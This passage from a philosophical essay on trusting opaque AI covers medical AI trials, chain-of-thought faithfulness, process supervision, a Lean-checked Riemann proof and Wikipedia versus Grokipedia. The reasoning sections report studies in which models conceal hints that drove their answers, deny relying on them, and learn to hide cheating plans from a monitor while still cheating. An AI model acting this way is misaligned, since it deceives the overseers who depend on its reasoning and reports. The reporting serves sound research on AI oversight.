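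The main reply is that patients need more from a doctor than an accurate answer. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that a doctor who follows an opaque system cannot tell a patient why it recommends one treatment over another, so the patient can't weigh the recommendation against her values. This objection is serious when the system recommends a treatment, because a recommendation already contains a judgement about which risks are worth taking, but it is weaker when the system only estimates a risk. A woman who learns that her chance of a recurrence is 10% can decide what to do without knowing how the system arrived at the figure, provided that the figure is right.

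In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue that opacity undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. They think that if a doctor can't tell when a normally reliable system has malfunctioned, the doctor is partly lucky when its answer is true. London could answer that doctors seldom have knowledge in this strict sense and have to act on probabilities anyway.

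Durán cites a case in which a model made accurate predictions that could have been dangerous to act on. Rich Caruana and his colleagues (2015) found that a model for predicting which pneumonia patients were in danger rated those with asthma as low-risk. The statistics were correct, because hospitals had been treating asthmatic patients more intensively and fewer of them had died. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the care that had lowered their risk. Caruana's team noticed the problem because they had also built models that people could read. A trial in which some patients received care according to the model might also have revealed it, but would have endangered those patients.

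Trials are nevertheless the strongest evidence on London's side, and one of the largest tested AI support in breast cancer screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system marked suspicious areas and rated each mammogram's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI support and 73.8% without it, and AI support did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown that it cut their reading workload by 44%.

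The percentages are the share of cancers found at screening rather than diagnosed by doctors before the next screening. The later diagnoses were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together the figures imply that screening with AI found roughly 29% more cancers. Some of these may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have hurt anyone, and finding those raises the percentage without helping the patient. Even so, researchers could learn all this without knowing how the system made its calculations.

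The trial supports London's case against refusing to use a system merely because it is opaque. It doesn't support letting the system work alone, because radiologists still read every mammogram, using the system's marks to see where to look. The researchers tested this whole arrangement, which is close to what Schmidt and Blatt recommend.

### Whether displayed reasoning is a visible process

Unlike a mammography system, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful when it includes what drove the answer. If the written reasoning were faithful, much of the opacity would be gone.

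In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were no shorter than the faithful ones, so brevity does not account for the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow these hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings their reasoning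 mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

These models are old by now, but the problem persists. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden extended the experiment by instructing models to report anything unusual in the question. The models still denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers, even when they had permission to use hints.

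*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is more encouraging. It repeated the hint experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through them at length, and the displayed reasoning almost always showed the model doing so. A model can't do a long calculation without writing it down, as it can when it follows a professor's opinion. Displayed reasoning is therefore better evidence about long, difficult work than about small nudges. Unfortunately, the patient's worry is nudges. If she writes that she really hopes she can take both drugs, her hope may tip the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

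Peters would point out that scientists, too, often give reasons that occurred to them only afterwards. Their colleagues can still check whether the reasons are good. Likewise, when a chatbot cites a trial and explains why it applies to a patient, a pharmacist can look up the trial. If the argument holds, it supports the answer even if the chatbot reached the answer some other way. Displayed reasoning is therefore useful to anyone who can check the argument. A user who can't check it would need an accurate report of how the system works, and displayed reasoning is much less dependable for that purpose.

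### Supervising the steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, proposed a more thorough remedy in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). Developers usually train a system by rewarding good results, and the system finds its own way of producing them. Stuhlmüller and Byun would instead build systems from steps that people can understand and supervise. A drug chatbot built this way might look up what each drug does, search for trials of the combination, extract the doses, compare the trial patients with the person asking, and then answer. Each step would receive only the output of earlier steps, so a pharmacist could see what went into it.

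Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that understanding a system's process matters most where its results come too late or are too hard to judge, as with long-range forecasts and policy advice. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts, although nobody had ever launched one like it. Stuhlmüller and Byun also think that rewarding results teaches systems to produce whatever looks good to the people scoring them.

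Early experiments gave the idea some support. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that models rewarded only for correct final answers got about as many right as models supervised on each step. But getting the steps right as well required feedback on the steps, or something that imitated it. Since then, much of the progress has come from rewarding results. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried scoring individual steps while developing R1 and had given it up, partly because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct.

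Supervising steps can also backfire when the steps are only displayed reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun's design is less exposed to this problem because a later step can use only what an earlier step has passed on. But a language model still carries out each step, and its workings are as opaque as before. Mistakes also add up. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time, which matches the open committee's accuracy rather than the oracle's.

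With this design, pharmacists who can't check a chatbot's final answer about a rare drug combination can often check whether it found the right trials and copied the doses correctly. Each step can then have its own track record, built from common questions as well as rare ones, which even a strict reliabilist should welcome.

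## Questions whose answers can be checked, and questions with no answer key

A pharmacist who can't check a chatbot's answer can sometimes check the steps that led to it. In mathematics, a computer can now check every step, which makes the author's record almost irrelevant. On moral and political questions, nobody can check the answer in a way that people who disagree would accept. Most questions, including the one about the two drugs, fall between these extremes.

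A question is checkable to the extent that someone can tell whether an answer is right without relying on the source that gave it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them, and the result is the same whether a professor or a stranger suggested them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

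In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs of this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, appear every year and almost all are wrong, so the record of such claims was a strong reason for doubt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Instead of a paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

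*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if the rules allow it. A human referee may let a gap pass because the author is famous or the referee is tired, but neither factor affects the kernel's check.

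Suppose that one in 1,000 claimed proofs by unknown authors is correct, and one in ten by distinguished authors. Suppose also that a hurried referee passes every correct proof and one in ten of the wrong ones. A proof that he passes has about a 1% chance of being correct if the author is unknown and a 53% chance if the author is distinguished. If he is replaced by a computer check that passes only one wrong proof in a million, the chances rise to 99.9% and 99.999%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why people need to rely on the author's record only when the check is weak.

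On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of another proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without Lean. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. If they had found none, mathematicians would still have had to ask who had read it and how carefully. By contrast, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof as correct after one day.

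### What people still have to trust

Even a small kernel can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the statement it was given, though Breitner has not seen one try this without being told to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. The Riemann proof passed several of these checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming set theory.

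People also have to trust the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these lets a mathematician pick an element from any nonempty collection. Hales cites work showing how to translate a version of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory plus some assumptions about very large infinite sets. Anyone who rejects the Riemann proof because of its axioms will therefore have to reject much other mathematics too.

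The formal statement is the easiest part to get wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false and nobody could prove it. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

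Such mismatches are common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by its models. Buzzard writes that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. A mismatch is much less likely for the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

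Most people can't carry out any of these checks. Benjamin Friedman says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He is right, but people are now trusting the dozens who compiled the code rather than its author, and any of those dozens could have become famous by finding a mistake. Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat his work. He and Sutherland ran the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) with Claude Code, another Anthropic product. This isn't a worry because nobody is relying on Claude's word for the outcome. The checkers are ordinary programs, and others who ran them got the same result.

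The check therefore moves the need for a good process from the author to the people who do the checking. In this case they worked in the open and followed four tests that Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared.

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a computer check could never do this job. They were writing about attempts to prove that computer programs work correctly. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use the result in their own work. Formal verifications of programs get none of this scrutiny because they are too long and tedious for anyone to want to read. Real programs also change constantly, and it is hard to specify exactly what they should do.

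The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor of the same journal. He later wrote that the three had made some excellent observations but had presented a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

The Riemann proof is strong evidence against part of the 1979 argument, since mathematicians accepted it before anybody had read it through. The argument's point about specification has held up better. De Millo and colleagues opened another version of the paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches the vague intuition behind it. A kernel can't check this match, so experts had to read Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis themselves.

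Two of the three, DeMillo and Lipton, returned to the subject two days before Alpöge's release. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution" because mathematicians don't have enough attention to read them all. The complaint is strongest for the papers without Lean code, three of which OpenAI had to retract over a sign error. When a theorem has a sound formal proof, readers can at least spend their attention on what it means instead of on whether it is true.

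De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. This definition matters a great deal to mathematicians, who mostly want to know why the hypothesis is true, but makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether it is. Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes in *After the heroes* (2026), said after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, whose second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines within five days. The reading, criticising and simplifying that De Millo and colleagues described are now happening, but after mathematicians have accepted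 the result.

### A mathematical result that the public cannot check

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on for security. In principle, other people could check such a discovery much as they checked the Riemann proof. But the companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Their secrecy is easy to defend, since publication could help attackers before anyone has replaced the vulnerable systems, but it means the public can judge the result only by who vouches for it.

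Three US agencies said on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. But he also said that his agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). The public doesn't know whether British experts then checked the mathematics themselves or passed on the American verdict. If they checked it, his statement is almost as strong evidence as a replication. If they passed it on, his statement adds very little, like the follower's agreement with his guru in Goldman's example.

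The parties also have their own interests. AI companies benefit when people think their models are powerful, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes as well as recommending them. But both companies have moved up their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, which suggests that they believe what they say. All this makes it very likely that the weaknesses are real.

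It tells people much less about how serious the discoveries are. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA, in a notice of its own, called the discoveries a significant threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for its most important systems. Nobody has told the public whether the discoveries weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the algorithms or break them completely. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to* (2026) reports that, without this information, speculation has become increasingly dire.

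Secret methods can sometimes be checked. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that they have a method without revealing it. Google used one in March 2026 to support its claim that a quantum computer with 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits could break a common form of encryption. Experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. But Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, reports that a team led by Keegan Ryan soon found that Google's first version could also be used to "prove" false claims, such as that a computer performing no logical operations could break the encryption. Google corrected the flaw in April.

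Ryan's team could find the flaw because Google had published the proof, even though it kept the method secret. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps do something similar, but they would have to reveal which algorithm they can attack and what resources the attack would take. They may have good reasons to withhold that too.

### Where nobody has an answer key

Questions about the cryptographic weaknesses have right answers that a few people can check. Some factual disputes, such as how a particular epidemic began, have a right answer that people may never establish. Moral and political answers are even harder to check. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the law should let terminally ill people get help to die. Even if there is a right answer, people who disagree have no shared way to find out whether the chatbot gave it.

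The philosopher Sarah McGrath made this point about human advisers in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Anyone can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but there is no similar check for a moral judgement. People have to score a moral adviser using their own moral views, which are what is in dispute. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each write an answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 40 of them. A chatbot that scores 90 on the liberal's key will score between 50 and 70 on the conservative's. Neither score is a measure of accuracy that both could accept.

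Asking people which advice they prefer doesn't solve the problem. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly above advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. These ratings measure what readers found convincing, and a persuasive writer could score well while being wrong.

Some people conclude that on questions with no answer key, only a procedure can justify relying on a source. They reason that if answers can't be scored against each other, the only way to justify one to people who reject it is to show that they had a fair say in how it was reached. Peter's pure epistemic proceduralism is a version of this view for democratic decisions.

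One reply is that facts still constrain the answers. Whether assisted dying should be legal depends partly on whether doctors can predict how long patients will live and on how often relatives put pressure on patients. Researchers can measure how often a chatbot gets these facts wrong. They can also check whether it contradicts itself or applies a principle only to one side's examples. These tests can't identify the right answer, but they can rule out many bad ones, so a track record still provides some evidence about whether to trust a chatbot on such questions.

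The other reply is that a fair procedure can endorse a bad answer. If 90 of 100 people vote, after a full and courteous discussion, to deny treatment to the other ten, the outcome is still wrong. A defender could say that no procedure is fair if it allows this, but she would then be using a judgement about outcomes to decide which procedures are fair. Another problem is who takes part, since Americans and Indians might choose very different rules for a chatbot that both use.

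These replies seem right to me as objections to the word "only".

A fair procedure for choosing a rule is a good reason to let that rule govern how a chatbot behaves, because its users have to live with some rule and disagree about which one. The fairness of the procedure is a much weaker reason to believe that the chatbot's moral opinions are true.

### Asking the public

AI companies have tried to supply such a procedure. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants added statements and voted on each other's, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into principles. About half of these overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written itself, but the public's version put more weight on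 objectivity and impartiality.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. The exercise had little influence on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

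The method also excluded the hardest questions. The voters fell into two groups, and the organisers left out statements that divided them, such as one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves a model without guidance on exactly the questions people wanted a procedure for.

OpenAI tried a different method in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to questions on which people's values differ. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings and the document largely agreed. OpenAI changed the document in some places where they didn't, but declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, citing the risk of large-scale targeting. That refusal may have been wise, but it also shows that the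 participants were advising the company, which kept the final decision.

Anthropic largely wrote the constitution it published in January 2026 by itself. Under it, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and keep its own opinions to itself, but state the facts plainly where the evidence is clear. Companies can measure part of this. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that scored models on how evenly they handled 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Both models are now old, and Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to grade the answers. A perfect score would show only that a model treats both sides equally, which is a fault when one side has the facts wrong.

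### Helping people argue

Another proposal is that AI systems should help people conduct such disputes rather than rule on them. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions while using them to improve the public discussion around them. If a user asked about assisted dying, a chatbot built on this idea would find the best advocates on each side, show which of their disagreements are about facts and which are about values, and direct the user to the advocates' own words.

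Community Notes, on the social network X, takes a similar approach. Users write notes that correct posts or add context, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since 2025 X has also let AI systems draft notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear.

This approach suits someone who is making up her own mind, because she can judge the arguments without accepting the chatbot as a moral authority. The chatbot still has influence because it chooses which advocates to show. Outsiders can check that choice by looking at whom it leaves out and asking those people whether the chatbot has described their position fairly. The approach is less helpful to a legislature or a hospital that has to adopt a rule by a deadline. These institutions will still need a procedure for deciding and a way to reopen the question later.

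## Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Since 2001, Wikipedia has let anyone reopen a question by editing almost any article at any time. Experts can check most of what it covers, so researchers have been able to measure how well this works. Grokipedia, a rival launched in October 2025, uses a language model to write articles and decide which corrections to accept. Many of its articles began as copies of Wikipedia's, so the two sites share a lot of text despite their very different processes.

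### How volunteers write an article

A reader who notices a mistake in a Wikipedia article can usually correct it at once, without giving a real name or showing any qualifications. The site keeps every earlier version and shows who made each change, if only under a pseudonym. Volunteers who watch the page are notified and can easily undo the change. If they disagree, they argue on the article's public talk page. Wikipedia's rules require contributors to take their claims from reliable published sources, leave out their own research and write from a neutral point of view. Anyone can tag a passage that breaks these rules. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can lock a page or ban a contributor.

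*Trolls, bans and reverts* (Lageard and Paternotte 2018) explains why it is surprising that Wikipedia works. Many contributors are amateurs, no version of an article is final, and some people insert falsehoods on purpose or wreck pages for fun. Deleting a good paragraph also takes less effort than writing one. In the paper's computer simulation of a single article, neither the power to undo changes nor the power to ban people kept the article reliable on its own, but the two together did. This is plausibly because undoing a change repairs the damage with little effort, while a ban stops the same person from doing it again. A simulation can't show what protects the real Wikipedia, but this one suggests that openness alone wouldn't be enough.

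Wikipedia doesn't verify its authors' credentials, so readers need some other reason to believe them. In *Open Source Production of Encyclopedias*, Paul de Laat compared six online encyclopedias and found that Wikipedia came closest to letting anybody write, while the Encyclopedia of Earth admitted only experts. He identifies the wiki process itself as one justification for believing unknown contributors. The strength of that justification depends largely on how often the process produces accurate content.

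### How accurate Wikipedia is

In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of entries on scientific topics, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopædia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. The experts found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia's entries and 123 in Britannica's. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. *On Trusting Wikipedia*, by the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2009), uses the raw data to calculate an average of 3.9 errors per entry for Wikipedia and 3.0 for Britannica. The number of errors varied more among Wikipedia's entries, with a standard deviation of 3.5 compared with 2.4 for Britannica's. More of Wikipedia's entries had no errors, but its two worst had more errors than Britannica's worst.

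The study covered only about 40 pairs of articles. By a rough calculation, two equally accurate encyclopedias would differ by this much about one time in six by chance. Britannica's editors rejected the study, complaining among other things that *Nature* had sent reviewers extracts of some articles and then counted missing material as omissions. *Nature*'s editors defended it, and Magnus sees no reason to think that its faults invalidated it or favoured Wikipedia. Sanger's point about having to trust the scorers applies here too. A bigger limitation is that the figures cover only science and are more than 20 years old.

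An average is also a poor guide to any particular article, because different volunteers maintain different articles. Magnus asked people to compare unlabelled philosophy entries from the two encyclopedias. One respondent described part of Wikipedia's bioethics entry as "pure axe-grinding", while another thought its entry on phenomenology was exemplary.

To test how quickly volunteers remove errors, Magnus planted false statements in Wikipedia's biographies of philosophers. Within 48 hours volunteers had corrected or flagged 10 of 28, or 36%, and he then removed the rest himself. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 54%. Other tests had gone very differently. A falsehood that Dan Tynan added to an executive's biography lasted three months and nearly 200 edits. In 2004 Alex Halavais planted 13 falsehoods from one account, and volunteers deleted them all within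 three hours because someone who noticed one checked the account's other edits. Magnus's figure allows for this effect, so it is a better guide to isolated mistakes. A public edit history seems to work best against people who make many damaging edits at once.

Fallis (2008), in *Toward an epistemology of Wikipedia*, reached a more favourable verdict by asking whether people are better informed because Wikipedia exists. Without it, he thinks, most would use less reliable free websites. Wikipedia also reaches more people, who can learn more from it and learn it faster. Fallis thinks these advantages arguably outweigh any shortfall in reliability. This is a convincing case for having Wikipedia, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe a particular sentence, which was Magnus's question.

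### Five ways of judging a claim

Magnus lists five ways in which people judge claims they find online, which overlap with Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts. He argues that Wikipedia weakens all of them to some degree:

- Authority: a reader believes a claim because it comes from a reliable source. A newspaper's editors stand behind everything in it, but nobody controls Wikipedia as a whole, and an expert may vouch for an article that somebody then changes.
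- Plausible style: she checks whether the author writes like, say, a physicist. On Wikipedia, volunteers who may know no physics tidy up other people's prose and so remove the signs of an amateur.
- Plausible content: she rejects claims that sound absurd. Volunteers have already deleted most of those, so the falsehoods that remain tend to sound true.
- Calibration (here in a different sense from the calibration of stated confidence): she checks the claims she knows about and trusts the rest if those are right. But other readers know the same things and will have corrected them, perhaps leaving mistakes everywhere else.
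- Sampling: she looks for agreement among several sources. Many websites copy from Wikipedia, sometimes from old versions, which makes the copying hard to spot.

Magnus illustrates the third point with a calculation. Suppose that only 10 of every 100 claims people add are true, and that people using common sense accept every true claim and 5% of the false ones. Volunteers who delete whatever sounds implausible will leave 10 true claims and four or five false ones. Nearly a third of what remains is false, and readers can't detect it by common sense. Fallis weighs this against the benefit of the deletions to readers who would otherwise have believed the absurd claims.

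A chatbot weakens all five, in some cases more than Wikipedia does. A company stands behind it, but its reliability varies from one kind of question to another, and a pharmacist who approved one answer hasn't checked the next. It writes about every subject in the same confident style, and even its false answers usually sound plausible. A patient who tests it on things she already knows will mostly ask about common matters, where it is most reliable. A second chatbot she asks may have learned from the same texts.

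Magnus's partial remedies depend on features that chatbots lack. He suggests that people who recommend an article should link to the dated version they read. Readers can also check the history and talk page to see whether a claim is new or disputed, though this won't expose a popular myth that volunteers have polished for years. A chatbot's user can't look up how it answered the same question for other people, or who objected. But she can ask it for sources and read them, which is also the cautious way to use Wikipedia.

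### An encyclopedia by a language model

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles generated by its language model, Grok. Musk thought Wikipedia was too liberal and promised a more accurate alternative. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all the articles within days and compared them with Wikipedia's. They found that 56% carried a notice saying the content came from Wikipedia. Some of the others copied Wikipedia without a notice, and the article on an Indian power station reproduced a typo.

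Grokipedia's sources were weaker than Wikipedia's, especially in the articles without the notice. Wikipedia's volunteers keep a list of sources that they consider unreliable or have blacklisted. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Using this list favours Wikipedia, whose volunteers wrote it, but Grokipedia's sources were also weaker by outside ratings of news sites. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources that the two encyclopedias cite. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and more than 1,000 conversations with Grok, including one about a Belgian politician that began with a user asking for dirt on him. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service for Wikipedia's data, though he did this research independently.

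Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia versions. The Grokipedia versions were longer, averaging 7,662 words to Wikipedia's 6,280, but had fewer references per 1,000 words (21 versus 35). Some closely matched Wikipedia's, while others were very different and cited news outlets further to the right, mainly in articles on politics, history and religion. The shift was modest, with the average share of left-leaning outlets falling from 31% on Wikipedia to 25% on Grokipedia. The political leaning of the outlets an article cites is only a rough guide to what the article says, and it doesn't show whether a claim is true.

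For *Epistemic Substitution* (2026), Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert collected 1,000 pairs of articles in September 2026 and had a language model sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. Academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia relied more on think tanks and campaigning organisations, and nearly five times as much on posts by private individuals. It had also begun to cite itself, 269 times in 29 articles.

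Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic websites among Grokipedia's most-cited sources than among Wikipedia's, which seems to contradict this. A likely explanation is that Wikipedia's volunteers often cite scholarly books through the Internet Archive or Google Books, which aren't counted as academic websites. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also found that the number of citations in a Grokipedia article rises almost in step with its length. They think this is consistent with a mechanical quota but can't confirm one. If there is a quota, the number of citations in an article is little evidence that its claims are well supported.

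In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models, including Grok, rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. Mehdizadeh and colleagues report that Vlahos and colleagues measured more ideological bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. The rating models may have leanings of their own.

### Whether Grokipedia is accurate

None of these studies measured how often Grokipedia is wrong. Mehdizadeh and colleagues state that their categories don't measure accuracy, and Triedman and Mantzarlis left open whether the cited sources support the claims. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that the two encyclopedias connect people and events in much the same way, but they didn't assess factual correctness either. A blind comparison like the one *Nature* ran in 2005 would help measure Grokipedia's accuracy,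 but nobody appears to have published one.

A few people have compared articles while knowing which encyclopedia they were reading. The journalist Bill Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him and none in Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's article was eight times as long, but at the same error rate, a 700-word article like Wikipedia's would still have had four errors. Another Grokipedia article mixed up his career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Adair founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and is well placed to check an article about himself, but his comparison covers only one person's biography.

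In *How Do Wikipedia And Grokipedia Compare?*, David Orban reached the opposite verdict on seven topics he knew well, such as Bitcoin and robotics. He preferred Grokipedia overall, though he gave both encyclopedias full marks for accuracy on every topic. Both men could be right, since a language model may do better on popular technical subjects than on the life of someone who shares a name with a baseball player.

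### How each site corrects mistakes

A Grokipedia article that copies Wikipedia word for word is as accurate as the original on the day it is copied. After that, its accuracy depends on how Grokipedia responds when facts change or someone finds a mistake. Readers can't edit articles themselves, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

For the first few months, Grok reviewed suggested edits to Grokipedia quickly. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, and that Grok approved 76.5% of factual corrections. The decisions stopped around April 24, 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including several about SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in June. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before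 and after the halt and found that none had changed. Adair notes that updates resumed in late September.

The public log of suggestions was unreliable too, which made it a poor basis for judging how well Grok handles corrections. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted suggestions as rejected because the passages they referred to no longer existed. For example, it listed nine of ten early changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

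Grokipedia's three minutes can't be compared directly with the 48 hours in which Wikipedia's volunteers caught only 36% of Magnus's falsehoods, because the three minutes began when somebody reported a problem, while Magnus was waiting for somebody to notice one. A reader who notices a mistake on Wikipedia can usually correct it immediately, although someone else may put it back. Wikipedia also doesn't depend on a single reviewer. If half the volunteers stopped work, the rest could carry on, and everyone could see what they had changed.

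The halt didn't immediately make Grokipedia's existing articles less accurate, so readers in late April had almost as much reason to believe them as a week earlier. By August, readers had considerably less reason to believe claims about anything that might have changed since. Chatbots can spread the outdated text further. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia.

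### Wikipedia's rules on generated text

In 2026, the German and English Wikipedia communities decided against letting language models write for them. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that the German community voted 208 to 108 to ban text that language models had created or edited, in a ballot that ended on February 15. The ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, but permits spelling and grammar corrections and translations that a person has fully checked. Some opponents thought such a decision should need a two-thirds majority, which the ban missed by three votes. Others objected that nobody can reliably tell who or what wrote a text.

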